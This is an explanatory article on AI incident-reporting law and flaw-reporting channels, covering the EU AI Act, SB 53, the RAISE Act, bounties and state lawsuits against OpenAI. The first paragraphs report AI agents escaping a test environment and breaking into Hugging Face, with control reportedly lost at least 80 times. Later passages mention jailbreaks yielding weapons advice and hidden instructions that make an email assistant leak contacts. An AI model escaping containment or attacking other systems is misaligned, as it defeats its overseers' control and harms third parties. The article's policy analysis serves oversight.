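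Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Texas brought a similar case under its deceptive trade practices law, as described in Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

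California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

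The penalties for deception in this case could also vary widely depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times. If a court found one violation per incident for 80 incidents and fined both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

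### What developers must report to governments

Lawmakers have written binding rules for AI developers. Most of these concern what a developer must tell the government after something has gone wrong, which the fourth commitment didn't cover.

| Rule | Who must report | What, and how quickly | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, without undue delay | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
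| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Providers of such models that sign it | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities under active attack and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
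| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | January 2027 |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These rules cover the biggest developers but not most of the 264 vendors in the Edinburgh study. The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more companies because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

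The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code also requires updates every four weeks until the company has resolved an incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In a comparison that included company reports up to October 2025, the institute found no public information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had frameworks they had not published, and OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, including some specific to AI safety.

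A researcher's report of a jailbreak will rarely trigger any of these duties. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves consequences such as a death, serious damage to property or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A test in which a chatbot gives weapons advice doesn't meet that definition. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports about some vulnerabilities before anyone suffers major harm, but only once a malicious attacker is exploiting them. Its introductory text exempts flaws found through good-faith testing.

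### What outsiders can report to developers

The same laws do much less for a person who wants to report a flaw to the developer.

| Rule | Channel to the developer | Bounty | Protection for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | Not required | None specific to them |
| EU code of practice | Required for serious incidents | Suggested as one way to monitor a model | Yes, for approved evaluators |
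| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Required for vulnerabilities, from December 2027 | Optional | None |
| California's SB 53 | A general means of contact | Not required | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | No dedicated channel for flaws | Not required | None |

None of these rules requires a company to pay anyone. The companies intended to keep the fourth commitment until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so it is hard to argue that these rules have replaced it.

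The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring the kind of reporting channel that security researchers are used to. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and publish information about those they have fixed. The act is stricter in these respects than the White House commitments, which did not require repairs.

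But the act was written for product security. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. Hidden instructions that make an email assistant leak a contact list would probably qualify. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice is much more doubtful, and a false answer or a biased ranking would almost certainly not qualify. The act covers products and the remote computing they depend on, so it more clearly covers a chatbot in a phone app than one available only through a website.

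The EU code has the strongest protection for researchers. Signatories promise to give independent external evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow conditions much like those of a safe harbour, including respect for users' data. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are far more generous than the confidentiality terms of the biology bounties, but they cover only evaluators that meet the company's published criteria, so they wouldn't protect a student who happens to find a jailbreak at home.

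California law requires developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new frontier model, but it doesn't require anyone to read the messages or treat them as flaw reports. It also requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so outsiders can report directly to the government, but only about such incidents. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer.

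SB 53 could nevertheless make some voluntary promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If a company wrote a bounty for jailbreaks into its framework and then closed the bounty without changing the text, California could act without having to show that any consumer cared. Leaving the bounty out of the framework avoids that risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend it.

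China took another approach in its 2023 rules on generative AI. As the Future of Life Institute notes, Article 14 requires providers to deal with illegal content and report it to the authorities. Article 15 requires them to set up an accessible complaints channel, publish how long they take to respond, and tell people the outcome. The rules mostly cover unlawful content and don't protect people who deliberately test a model, but they show that a government can require a public channel and a published response time.

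### Later voluntary pledges

The White House's wording reappeared in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies initially signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies affirmed a list of existing good practices, including to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". This text is even vaguer than the original because it doesn't mention bounties, contests or prizes, but it extended the promise to xAI and to companies outside the United States. xAI's promise makes the unanswered email about a chemical-weapon jailbreak harder to excuse, although xAI could still say that it had a bounty for security flaws and that the text required no more.

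Trump said the September 2026 accord was "morally" binding when asked whether it was binding, according to ABC News. Its reported terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask a company how it handles reports from the public, but none of these measures would by itself give researchers a place to report a jailbreak.

### Whether the law should require a channel

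The best argument for a legal duty is that it would reach companies that never volunteered. More than a third of the AI vendors in the Edinburgh study had no reporting channel. A pledge by sixteen companies can't help someone who finds a flaw in another company's product. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are less likely to work when they need companies to act together, which is a serious problem when a jailbreak affects several models.

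A legal duty could also make reporting channels easier to find. Many of the AI flaw researchers Longpre and colleagues talked to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and many people post jailbreaks on social media instead. A law could require a single address in a standard place, and an inspector could check for it in a few minutes.

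The strongest objection is that nobody has settled what such a channel should accept. Levine (2023), then the FTC's consumer-protection director, said in the speech *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* that there was no clear consensus even on the objectives for reporting AI vulnerabilities. Three years later, Longpre and colleagues found that reporting systems still sorted flaws into incompatible categories. A law that used the security definition of a vulnerability would leave out most jailbreaks, but one that covered every flaw would apply even to a wrong date in a chatbot's answer.

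Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring companies to receive and acknowledge reports, without specifying which flaws to fix or pay for. A broad definition of a flaw would then cause fewer problems, because a company could send an automatic reply to a complaint about a wrong date and pass a report of a universal jailbreak to an engineer.

The work of handling reports is a more serious objection for small firms. Google received about 140 reports in the first year of its AI rewards. If each took four hours to check, that would be 560 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. A small company would normally get fewer reports, but it might have no security staff, and automated submissions could overwhelm it. An exemption for small firms would solve this but would leave out many of the companies that have no reporting channel now. A lighter duty to publish an address and acknowledge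 reports would add little work.

Levine's speech also offers some evidence about voluntary rules. He thought self-regulation could succeed if it had clear objectives, an independent body to run it, and a legal framework with an outside enforcer. In his account, privacy self-regulation sped up after the FTC asked Congress for a law in 2000, and collapsed after the agency dropped the request. This is one official's reading of one industry. The 2023 commitments had no independent body and no enforcer, though companies did face the prospect of federal legislation, a threat that has since weakened.

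Even if a law required reporting channels, companies could still ignore the reports they received. xAI already had a safety address when it left the chemical-weapon report unanswered, so requiring it to publish one would have changed nothing. A company that ignored its inbox would find it harder to comply with a law that required it to acknowledge reports within a fixed time and publish how many it received and how many led to a change. Regulators could also send test reports, as Jones did in 2024, and follow up with the companies that didn't answer.
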